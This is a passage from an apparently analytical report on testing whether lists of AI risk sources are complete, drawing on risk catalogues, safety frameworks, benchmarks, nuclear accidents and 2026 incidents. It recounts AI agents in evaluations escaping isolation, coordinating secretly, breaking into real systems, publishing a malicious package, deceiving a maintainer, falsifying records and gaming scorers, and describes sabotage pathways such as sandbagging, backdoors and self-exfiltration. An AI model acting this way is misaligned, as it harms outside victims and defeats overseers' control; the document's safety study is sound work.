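A stricter rule is to wait until the workshop participants stop proposing new risk sources, then bring in people with a different background. If the newcomers add ten serious sources in an afternoon, the first group ran out of ideas before it had found all the risks. Adding none would give the developer better evidence that the list is complete than another unproductive session with the first group, although the newcomers may share some of that group's blind spots.

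### Checking the list against a catalogue

Catalogues bring in ideas from people who did not take part in the risk assessment. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) compiled a database from other researchers' classifications of AI risk. The March 2026 version, published in the journal *Patterns*, holds 1,725 entries from 74 documents.

The researchers searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers in April 2024. These searches, together with citation searches and experts' suggestions, produced 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these and excluded the other 9,343 once their software predicted that further screening was unlikely to find anything relevant. They assessed 91 documents in full and kept 43. Between May 2024 and December 2025, experts recommended another 122 documents, of which 31 met the criteria.

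Slattery and colleagues then copied each document's categories and subcategories into the database. Many documents describe the same risks, so the 1,725 entries cover fewer than 1,725 different risks. To sort the entries, the researchers tried to fit them into existing classifications and revised the classifications until they worked. One of the two resulting taxonomies records who or what causes a risk, whether they intend it, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The other groups risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks" and "Multi-agent risks". The researchers placed 87% of the entries in a subdomain. The rest lacked detail or did not fit the researchers' definition of a risk.

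This method ensures that the taxonomy covers the risks in the 74 documents, but it gives no evidence about risks that all 74 omit. The search also excluded non-English documents and those about a single sector or a single category of risk, where a specialist might have recorded an unusual risk.

Each framework is much less complete than the combined catalogue. A typical framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the range is from 1 to 20, so none covers them all. Only 7% of the frameworks include multi-agent risks, so a developer that picked ten frameworks at random would have about a 48% chance (0.93¹⁰) of missing that category.

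The number of entries in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's repository is still growing. According to its *Repository Update* (2025), the first version had about 770 categories from 43 frameworks in August 2024, and the nine frameworks added in December 2025 brought in roughly 200 more. Many of these will be old risks under new names. Eligible documents seem to be running out faster than new categories. Half of the 44 documents that experts recommended up to March 2025 were eligible, but only 9 of the next 78 were.

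Slattery and colleagues suggest that developers use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews and the taxonomies to structure safety cases. The coding company could check its original list of three risk sources this way. Malware belongs under cyberattacks, the mistaken command under lack of capability or robustness, and the planted instructions under security vulnerabilities. The made-up package names, which are not on the list, would belong under robustness or under security vulnerabilities, whose description mentions software development toolchains. But the company already has an entry under each of those headings, so it would tick both and still miss the made-up package names.

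Koessler and Schuett (2023), who reviewed risk assessment techniques from other industries in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, warn that a taxonomy can give a false sense of completeness. The coding company's checklist is an example. It helps the company find empty headings, where it should look further or explain why the subject is out of scope, but a ticked heading means only that the list has at least one entry there. The company would be more likely to find the packages if it read the individual database entries under each heading and asked how each one could happen to its own agent.

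The Repository cannot be used to estimate the size of an omission, because it contains no data on likelihood, severity or interactions between risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) addressed part of this gap with a Delphi study in which 272 experts prioritised 24 risk domains from the Repository (summarised in *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*). The experts judged that, on current trajectories, 18 of the 24 domains carry at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*).

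These judgements help a developer decide which domains to analyse first, but agreement about the importance of 24 domains is not evidence that the list is complete. The ratings also cannot be combined into a total risk. A calculation that gives an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸) assumes that the 18 risks are separate and independent, and that each has a probability of exactly 10%. Slattery and colleagues state that their domains overlap. For example, an attack with a weapon that an AI system helped design would fall under both "dangerous capabilities" and "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". This overlap is harmless in a checklist, but a safety case that adds up risks would count the same attack twice.

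The Delphi study and the Repository share a taxonomy and several researchers, so a developer that cites both adds little independent support for a claim that its list of risk sources is complete.

### What developers commit to in public

Developers of frontier AI publish safety policies, often called frameworks, that describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% on a criterion means the framework does not mention the subject, 10% means it barely acknowledges it, and 100% means it meets the highest standard.

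Risk identification accounts for a quarter of the overall score. The table shows how the researchers divided that quarter and how the companies did.

| Criterion | Weight within risk identification | Highest company score | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the main risks in the literature | 20% | 75% | 25% |
| Justifies the risks it excludes | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Searches openly for unknown risks | 20% | 10% | 0% |
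| Builds, publishes and validates risk models | 40% | 41% | 14% |
| Risk identification as a whole | 100% | 32% | 16% |

The second and third rows matter most for a completeness claim. Only OpenAI (50%), Anthropic (25%) and G42 (25%), an Emirati company, scored above 10% for justifying exclusions. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, but Stelling and colleagues found that neither explains why the excluded risks fail those criteria. Cohere leaves out radiological and nuclear risks and self-replication because, it says, studies of their likelihood are methodologically immature. Immature studies leave the likelihood uncertain, so a safety case would still need to allow for these risks.

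For the open-ended search, the researchers wanted companies to commit to looking for unknown risks before deployment and to specify the time, access and expertise involved. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero. Amazon received 10%, and G42 and NVIDIA 7% each, for brief references to new or emerging risks. OpenAI went further in an early version of its framework, promising a dedicated workstream to find new categories of risk and describing its list as "almost certainly not exhaustive". Stelling and colleagues cite this version as evidence that the gap has not always existed.

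Meta does better after release, scoring 63% for monitoring deployed models for novel risks and feeding its findings back into its risk models. This could shorten the time an omitted risk goes unnoticed, but the initial safety case would still have gone ahead without accounting for that risk.

The scores measure what companies promise in one type of document. A company may search for unknown risks without saying so, or promise a search and then do it badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework. They assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Even so, an outside reader cannot credit a developer with a search that it has not described.

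For chatbots, the scoring treats cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control as the main risks. A framework that covers all four and breaks loss of control down further also satisfies the criterion on exclusions, even if it doesn't explain why it omits other risks. A perfect score on both criteria would therefore show only that a company's list matches the researchers' list.

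METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares policies from the same twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It counts how many policies contain each of nine elements. All twelve include safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a process for updates. Nine include capability thresholds, and seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in tests. None of the nine elements is a process for identifying risks, although METR explains that threat models, meaning plausible paths to catastrophic harm, inform the thresholds. The latest edition in METR's list of publications as of April 2026 is from December 2025, so this comparison also predates Anthropic's new policy.

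The policies' threat models are very similar. Eleven of the twelve cover biological or chemical weapons, and eleven cover cyberattacks or malware. Six cover AI systems that automate AI research. Only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's policies cover manipulation.

This agreement is good evidence that the threats on the shared list deserve attention, but it is weak evidence that the list includes all the main risks. The companies did not reach their lists independently. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and all twelve companies signed the same commitments at or after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They also read much of the same research.

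In the coding agent example, the entry in METR's table of threat models closest to the made-up package names is "insecure code generation", which only Cohere's policy includes. Cohere's policy also scores lowest of the twelve, at 10%, for covering the risks in the literature. The low score is fair because the policy contains little about catastrophic misuse, but a company that copied only the highest-scoring policies would have missed the one entry that might have led it to identify the made-up packages as a risk.

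### Lists built from what developers can test

Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, are another tempting source for a list of risks, because each one gives a developer a subject to list and a score to report straight away. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and sorted them by whether researchers are aware of the risk and whether they understand it.

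| Type of risk | Meaning | Example of a benchmark's subject | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Verified risks that people actively monitor | Fixed prompts designed to get past safeguards | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Behaviour that people anticipate but do not fully understand | Automatically generated variants of known attacks | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Documented problems that safety testers rarely look for | Failures on data unlike the training data | 5 |
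| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody foresaw | Herding among interacting AI agents | 2 |

About 81% of the benchmarks thus test for risks that researchers already know and understand. Yu and colleagues warn that this can create unwarranted confidence, because a system that does well on tests for anticipated risks may still be vulnerable to others. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks specify which risks they cover, so a developer often cannot tell which risks a good score leaves untested.

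The counts measure researchers' effort, and many of the 170 benchmarks may test the same few dangers, so 81% is not the share of AI risk that people already understand. The label "unknown unknowns" should not be taken literally, because nobody can write a test for a risk that no one has imagined. The two benchmarks in that row use methods open enough to reveal behaviour that their designers did not specify, such as having a language model write large numbers of new tests.

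The figure of five benchmarks for documented but neglected problems is perhaps the most useful one for a developer, because these omissions are comparatively easy to fix. Fixing them means using knowledge that already exists in another part of the field. The made-up package names would be a risk of this kind if software security specialists had written about them and the coding company's safety team had not read their work.

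Benchmark scores are also poor estimates for the risks that do reach the list. According to Yu and colleagues, 166 of the 210 benchmarks rely mainly or only on the proportion of binary outcomes, such as pass or fail, and only 36 distinguish between levels of severity. To show why exposure matters, they multiply the rate at which a model fails to refuse harmful requests by how common such requests are in real conversations. For one model, refusal rates were 97.8% for self-harm and 84.8% for sexual content, which look fairly similar. But requests of the second type were over a hundred times as common:

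- Self-harm: 0.022 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.00001
- Sexual content: 0.152 × 0.0593 ≈ 0.009

The second result is about 800 times the first. (The paper gives 0.0012 for sexual content, which does not follow from its inputs.) A developer that drops a risk from its list because the refusal rate is high could therefore be dropping one of the larger risks.

A list built from existing tests tends to leave out risks that are hard to test. Stelling and colleagues report that OpenAI and Meta explicitly include "measurable" among their criteria for deciding which risks to include. Measurability is a sensible requirement for a threshold, because a threshold that nobody can measure has no practical effect. But requiring it for the list of risk sources puts every unmeasurable risk into *U*, the residual risk from unlisted sources, where the safety case has no estimate for it.

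Analysts can avoid this by listing the risk sources before anyone chooses the tests, as described earlier. Suppose the coding company lists 20 sources and finds benchmarks for 12. The other 8 stay on the list, and the company has to limit their risk in some other way, for example by restricting what the agent can install. If it had started from the benchmarks, it would have listed only the 12 sources, each with a test result, and the list would not have shown that 8 were missing.

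## Incidents and open-ended testing as a check on the list

Incidents can reveal risks that experts, catalogues and benchmarks miss, because an accident can have causes that nobody on the safety team considered.

A developer can use incidents to test a list of risk sources retrospectively. It takes a list with a known date, collects the harmful or nearly harmful events that happened afterwards, and marks each one. An event is "listed" if an entry describes how it came about, "broad" if it only fits under a general heading, and "absent" if no entry fits. Suppose 4 of the coding company's 10 incidents that year were listed, 5 were broad and 1 was absent. Its list scores 90% if broad matches count and 40% if they don't.

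Hindsight raises the score. Once people know that a malicious package caused the damage, the heading "security vulnerabilities" seems to cover it, though nobody who read the heading in January thought of packages. The vaguest entries benefit most, because an entry such as "the agent's code causes damage" covers the damage whatever its cause. A stricter rule is to count an event as listed only if records from before the event show that the entry led to a relevant test, safeguard or estimate. The developer can also mix in invented events that could not happen to its system. If the markers match most of those to entries on the list too, a high score on the real events is weak evidence that the list is complete.

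Successful safeguards lower the score, which is the share of incidents that come from listed sources. Suppose a system has 20 risk sources, the list names 16 of them, and each would cause five incidents a year without safeguards. If safeguards stop 90% of the incidents from listed sources, 8 of those remain, along with 20 from unlisted sources. The score is then 29%, even though the list names 80% of the sources. This is an unfair measure of the analysts' work, but it is the figure a safety case needs, because unlisted sources cause 71% of the incidents that still happen.

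### The nuclear record

The best-known list of risk sources to test comes from nuclear power. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, usually called WASH-1400, analysed two American plants, Surry and Peach Bottom, and put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to that risk than the sudden rupture of a large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on.

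A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported on the study in 1978. It could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low, but it thought the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. The group also said that no set of event trees and fault trees can be mathematically complete, and that analysts should try to show that whatever they omit contributes little to the risk. It was not convinced by the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

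In March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open after a routine disturbance, and coolant escaped. The operators misread their instruments, believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power, a tsunami then flooded the backup generators, and three cores melted.

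| Accident | Contributor | Treatment in WASH-1400 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Coolant escapes through a small opening | A leading contributor to the risk | Listed |
| Three Mile Island | Operators misunderstand the situation and turn down working equipment | Human error, mostly as a failure to carry out a required step | Broad |
| Fukushima | The plant loses outside power and its backup generators | Included in the fault trees | Listed |
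| Fukushima | A flood disables the backup equipment of several reactors | Floods considered, and judged a small contributor | Broad |
| Fukushima | Several reactors on one site fail together | Reactors analysed one at a time | Absent |

WASH-1400 drew attention to the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island, which people often cite as a vindication of the study. The table suggests its record is more mixed. If an assessor marked only whole accidents, both would count as listed, under "small loss of coolant" and "loss of all power". The gaps appear only when the assessor marks each contributor separately. They concern human actions and what several failures had in common, which Slovic and colleagues also said experts tend to overlook.

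The comparison with Fukushima is a little unfair, since WASH-1400 covered American plants. The Japanese operator's own probabilistic studies are a better test, and they dealt mainly with failures inside the plant. In 2008, the company's staff calculated that a tsunami at the site could exceed 15 metres, far above the height the plant was prepared for. The company commissioned further study but had not raised its defences by 2011. Three Mile Island also had a precedent. In 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the cooling, though they recovered in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer wrote a warning, but it never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

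Fires illustrate a different failure. WASH-1400 considered them, so they count as listed. But when the NRC reassessed the same two plants in 1990, it estimated that fires at Peach Bottom contributed about four times as much to the frequency of core damage as all failures that began inside the plant's own systems. A retrospective test should therefore record each entry and its estimate.

### Agents that acted outside their tests

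In 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had attacked real targets during safety tests. The largest case began at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Outside investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

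Many of these agents had been given tasks that were impossible to solve because of mistakes in the tasks. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents looked for a way to fool the automated scorer, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack earned them no extra points because they were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not have.

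The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of those runs, Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the test environment had left a connection open. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reported a fourth case in September.

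One of the three July cases is close to the coding agent example. A model found fictional instructions for staff to install a software package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on the real public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The attacker here was the agent itself, rather than a person exploiting a name that an agent made up, so this would be a separate risk source on the company's list.

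The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed a similar event in August. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise in which agents were deliberately given internet access. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

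Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October in which agents in another organisation's alignment evaluation probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated its staff, but did not reach private data. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) mentions agents that accessed Australia's Medicare statistics service and altered a third party's database during training or evaluation.

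### Whether earlier lists had named the causes

A strict retrospective test needs a document written before the events, and many organisations may not have a suitable one. Ziosi and colleagues write that most do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is suitable because it dates from February, and the company's earliest incident was in April. It covers four categories of catastrophic risk, including sabotage, in which a model uses its access within an organisation to tamper with "that organization's systems or decision-making" and so raises the risk of a later catastrophe. The report lists eight pathways for sabotage and adds a section for others. None of the eight titles mentions test environments. The nearest is "Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation", but Anthropic says that no model in the July cases copied itself out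 or deliberately tried to escape. Harm to outside victims through test environments is at best a broad match with these titles.

Coordination among agents does appear, under the heading "Limited opportunity for collusion", in the argument that the model could not undermine Anthropic's assessment of its alignment. An assessor could fairly mark collusion as listed for that purpose, but the heading alone does not show that anyone had considered agents in separate tests pooling their work against an outsider.

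These marks don't refute the *Risk Report*, which covers only a small number of catastrophic risks. Intrusions at three companies are far from catastrophic, but they show a mechanism that a more capable system could use to cause greater harm. A list of catastrophic risks should include that mechanism.

Other lists had similar gaps. Goemans and colleagues' cyber template explicitly left out AI systems that act on their own, so it would have excluded all of these events. Mylius's hazard analysis assumed that pre-deployment testing was already done. The AI Risk Repository has a subdomain for multi-agent risks, but few of the frameworks it draws on include them. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a 2025 review of five companies' policies, Collman, Rogero and Brewer pointed out that Anthropic's policy had standards for deployment and security but none for training or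 development. The three reviewers expect superintelligent AI to end in disaster, but the gap they identified doesn't depend on that view. Several of these documents started looking for risks at release or left the earlier stages to someone else, and the harm came from those earlier stages.

The organisations' own accounts reveal more about what they had expected, although they wrote them afterwards.

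| Contributor | What the organisation had expected | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cheat to get a higher score | OpenAI had studied this for a decade | Listed |
| Agents reach the internet from a test | OpenAI had controls against it | Listed |
| Agents misuse internet access they have been given | AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models | Listed, with an outdated estimate |
| Isolated agents coordinate | OpenAI calls the coordination "unexpected" | Absent |
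| Agents target real people to finish a task | AISI did not anticipate it | Absent |

AISI says it did not revisit its judgement about internet access quickly enough as models improved. This resembles the treatment of fires in WASH-1400, which listed them as a source of risk but estimated that risk wrongly. OpenAI's technical report attributes the Hugging Face attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. It adds that people may miss attack paths when they assess weaknesses separately.

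"Absent" also depends on whose knowledge counts. One of OpenAI's teams saw agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June, responders to an alert linked unusual network activity to a test whose agents were using such a board, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop. The leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July still did not know about the board or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on these signs. Collman and colleagues explain that the petroleum industry often calls a risk "unknown" if the institution did not expect it, even if somebody there knew about it. Investigators of accidents and near misses are supposed to document such risks. By the industry's definition, coordination among agents was unknown at OpenAI until July, as the tsunami risk was at Fukushima until 2011.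 A developer that runs the retrospective test on its own alerts and near misses could find such risks before they cause an accident.

### What incident counts can bound

Incidents can also give a rough idea of how much is still missing. Suppose a database holds 100 classified incidents, and 12 of them are the only one of their type. The Good-Turing method, which the previous section applied to experts' lists, puts the chance that the next incident will be of a new type at about

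12 / 100 = 12%.

This is because, if you remove each incident from the database in turn, exactly 12 would have been new to someone who knew only the other 99. The method assumes that the next incident comes from the same mixture as the first 100.

The estimate depends heavily on how people classify and count incidents. Anthropic's three July cases involved six runs, four in one case and one in each of the others. If each case is a type and each run is an incident, two of the six incidents are the only ones of their type, and the estimate is 33%. If each case counts as one incident and each is its own type, the estimate is 100%. If they all belong to the type "model enters real systems during a test", the estimate is 0%. Three cases are too few to rely on, but the same choices can also change the estimate from a large database.

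A second method applies when nothing has happened. If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*,

known as the rule of three. A thousand independent runs without an incident therefore support the claim that the chance per run is below about 0.3%.

Neither method gives much information about rare catastrophes. Suppose the database gains 100 incidents a year, and one type of catastrophe happens once in 10,000 years. That type makes up one in a million incidents, so it accounts for 0.0001 percentage points of the 12%. If the tolerable risk is also 1 in 10,000 a year, this type alone accounts for all of it, yet removing it would barely change the Good-Turing estimate.

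The rule of three needs too many trials. Showing that the yearly risk is below the coding company's limit of 10 in 100,000 would take 30,000 independent years of operation without a catastrophe. Running 30,000 copies of the agent for one year would not be enough, because the copies share the same flaws and one malicious package could reach them all. The model would probably be obsolete long before the company had collected the data.

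A small chance of catastrophe per run can still mean many catastrophes per year. None of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed led to a catastrophe, so if the runs were independent, the chance per run would be below about 2 in 100,000. At that bound, a company whose customers start ten million runs a year could have about 210 catastrophes a year.

A bound also applies only to the conditions of the trials. Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or about 8%. About 0.004% of Anthropic's runs involved a break-in, a rate roughly 1,900 times lower. The two reviews defined an incident differently, and AISI's agents had open internet access by design, so neither rate is a good guide to the other setting.

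Reviewers must also be able to see the event. If they would notice only half of all incidents, a clean record supports a bound twice as high as if they would notice them all. Agents may make incidents harder to notice, since METR found that some had worked out how to make a record show a different command from the one they ran. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small.

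Analysts can get further by counting precursors, which are events that get past some of the safeguards before another one stops them. The NRC began to track them in nuclear plants after the Lewis review. As an AI example with invented figures, suppose agents make five serious attempts a year to plant malicious code in widely used software, human reviewers miss 1 in 100, and 1 in 1,000 of those missed causes a billion-dollar loss. The yearly risk is

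5 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00005,

or 5 in 100,000. Only the first factor comes from counting incidents in this example. The other two need a risk model and some evidence about the remaining safeguards, and AISI warns that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The calculation covers only routes that have already produced a precursor.

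### How incidents reach a database

An incident enters a public database only if somebody notices it, decides to disclose it (most disclosure is voluntary) and gives enough detail for others to classify it.

Some incidents go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's earliest case dated from April, but the company didn't find it until late July, after OpenAI's announcement gave it a reason to look. The two affected organisations it could reach had not detected the intrusion themselves.

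Companies also take time to disclose incidents, and often don't fully explain the cause. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on a ledger kept by Manifold Security, which sells AI security products. The ledger lists 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, so a database is always least complete for the newest systems. Only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version. Only 24% fully explained the root cause, so for about 45 of the 59 incidents an outsider cannot reliably tell whether the cause was on anyone's list.

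Incident counts also depend on how databases group and date events. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, combines the break-ins at three organisations into a single record dated 1 September, although they took place between April and July. A monthly count of records would show them as one incident in September.

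Reports can distort the Good-Turing estimate as well as the totals. After one company discloses a new type of incident, others search their logs for it, as Anthropic did. Suppose this adds 50 reports of a known type to the database of 100. The estimate falls from 12% to 12 / 150 = 8%, even though nobody has looked for new types. Incidents that companies are unwilling to admit also lower the estimate, because a type that nobody reports cannot appear even once.

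Outside investigators face some of the same pressures. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation and could remove non-public information from its report, though METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR also acknowledges that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its findings.

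These problems matter less when a developer uses a database to find missing entries. A single well-described incident shows that a risk source exists, however many others went unreported. The coding company could read each case, ask how it might happen to its own agent, and add whatever its list lacks. It should not assume that a type of incident is rare because the database doesn't include it.

### Open-ended red teaming

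A developer can also try to produce incidents itself under controlled conditions. In open-ended red teaming, testers get the system, time and a general goal, and they report any route to harm, whether or not it is on the list. The developer can then mark each finding as listed, broad or absent, as in the retrospective test.

AISI's exercise in July shows what a test with an open goal can reveal, although AISI designed it to compare two simulated networks, using seven models, rather than to search for new risks. The agents had to solve a cyber challenge and could choose how. One agent invented identities to deceive a maintainer. Another left public offers of help and instructions, which later agents working on the same challenge found and used. AISI says the behaviour was more extensive and more severe than it had anticipated.

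The exercise's results would not have revealed this, because a pass-or-fail score shows only whether the agent solved the challenge. The first sign was an alert from AISI's general security monitoring about unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff then checked every run with automated scans and expert reading. Open-ended testing therefore needs someone to examine what the system did along the way, which can be expensive. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts from the OpenAI case and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. It still had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

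Tests tend to become less open-ended after a discovery. OpenAI used what it learned from the Hugging Face attack to help its monitors spot the same kinds of behaviour in past training runs, and found that unauthorised communication had increased during one run. But a monitor tuned to known behaviour only checks for risk sources already on the list, so the developer needs a separate budget for testers who look for unlisted ones.

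A developer can estimate how many faults the testers miss by adapting capture-recapture and planting faults for them to find. Suppose it hides 10 faults in the coding agent's test environment, and the red team finds 7 of them along with 14 genuine ones. If genuine faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the team has found about 70% of both, so there are about 14 / 0.7 = 20 genuine faults, of which 6 remain. Planted faults, like the sources removed in a pruning test, are probably easier to find than genuine ones, so 6 is more likely to be too low than too high.

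The 2026 incidents also show that the test environment is a risk source. AISI now plans live monitoring, tighter controls on internet access, and checks that each task has an intended solution. The tighter controls will make some behaviours harder to discover, since an agent in a sealed environment cannot try to deceive a real maintainer. Testers could simulate the maintainer, but the agent may behave differently if it suspects a simulation. In Anthropic's package case, the model noted that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that the internet it had reached was fake. AISI cannot yet say when its own agents understood that their actions were real.

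Even a skilled red team that finds nothing provides limited evidence that the list is complete. By the rule of three, 20 independent sessions without a new risk source are compatible with a 15% chance that the next session will find one. Customers will also use the system far more than the testers did. If a red team spends 2,000 hours with the coding agent and customers then run 100,000 copies at once, the customers will match those hours in 72 seconds.

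## Published completeness claims and their outside reviews

Incidents and tests can add risk sources to a list, but a developer eventually has to argue that it has searched enough. Anthropic has made this argument several times since October 2025, in reports on whether its models might sabotage the organisations that use them. In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind instead named two abilities that a model would need to cause severe harm and argued that its model lacked at least one of them. Outsiders have reviewed work by both companies.

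### Nine representative pathways

In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would, on its own initiative, take misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It judged this risk "very low, but not completely negligible". The report does not cover lesser forms of misalignment, such as flattering users, or cases in which people's harmful intentions play a central role.

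Anthropic wrote the pilot as practice for more capable models. Its policy at the time required such an argument only for models that crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and Anthropic had determined that Opus 4 did not. According to the version history of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), the argument had to identify "the most immediate and relevant" risks from models with misaligned goals. A developer could meet that requirement without claiming that its list was complete.

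The pilot analyses nine pathways:

| Pathway | What the model would do |
|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Hold back effort across much of the company's safety research |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Spoil particular projects |
| Code backdoors | Hide weaknesses in code for a later misaligned model to use |
| Poisoned training data | Corrupt the data that will shape future models |
| Leaks | Harm its developer by releasing proprietary information |
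| Self-exfiltration | Copy itself out of the company and operate on its own |
| Rogue internal deployment | Keep running inside the company without oversight |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | Undermine research at another well-resourced company |
| Sabotage within major governments | Undermine official decisions |

Anthropic focused on models working inside the company or a major government because it believed a model would have the most powerful means of causing harm there. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, one of the people behind the pilot called the nine pathways "representative".

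A representative list of pathways is easier to produce than a complete one, but analysts need a reason to think the pathways they left out are no worse than the ones they chose. Pollsters get such a reason by picking respondents at random. Anthropic's analysts picked the pathways that seemed most important to them, so they could not have picked one that nobody had thought of.

Three general claims about Opus 4 protect against unlisted pathways better than the list does. Anthropic argued that the model was unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. In one test of the second claim, the model had to complete a harmless main task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing the side task. When Opus 4 reasoned at length before acting,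 it could not avoid mentioning the side task.

If these claims are true, they lower the risk from any pathway that requires long, careful and hidden work, including pathways no analyst has thought of. Anthropic acknowledged that the claims give less reassurance about harm from a single action. It was also not highly confident that its sabotage tests had drawn out everything the model could do.

Anthropic did not consider the general claims sufficient on their own, so it also wrote a couple of pages on each pathway, stating how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its goals, the company's capacity to detect and respond, and anything specific to that pathway. The nine pathways take up about 14 pages, and the section on all other pathways takes up less than one.

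### Changes in February and April 2026

Leaks were the pathway Anthropic was least able to rule out in the pilot, but they no longer appear among the eight pathways in its February 2026 Risk Report. There is a case for removing them, since the pilot also describes leaks as the furthest of the nine from direct catastrophic harm. However, any risk they contribute now belongs to the unlisted sources, and a reader can't tell from the eight titles that Anthropic once found another pathway harder to rule out than any of them.

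Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) covers a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Its threat model excludes "honest mistakes" and intentional misuse, so the coding agent's made-up package names would be out of scope, however much damage they caused.

Three days later, Anthropic issued corrections clarifying that certain passages referred to risks from failures similar to those it had already identified in Mythos Preview, and "not all future alignment risks". It also clarified that its red-teaming had tested one key component of a monitoring system, not all of it. Readers of the first edition could have mistaken an argument about known kinds of failure for one about all kinds.

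### The split in the August 2026 report

Anthropic gave the argument a formal structure in its August 2026 Risk Report, which covers events up to 15 July. The report has three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. For misalignment, Anthropic mainly considers Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2. The eight pathways are the nine in the table above, excluding leaks.

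The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through the document claim by claim. Anthropic defines a misaligned computation as one that could influence a model's output and that a reasonable person with full understanding would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The quantity it wants to limit is the total catastrophic harm to expect from such computations after safeguards have done their work. It divides the total into three parts:

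total harm = covered + uncovered + engineered.

Engineered harm comes from misalignment that a person or an AI system introduced deliberately, for example by poisoning training data. All other misalignment emerges naturally. The resulting harm is covered if it occurs through one of the eight pathways and uncovered otherwise.

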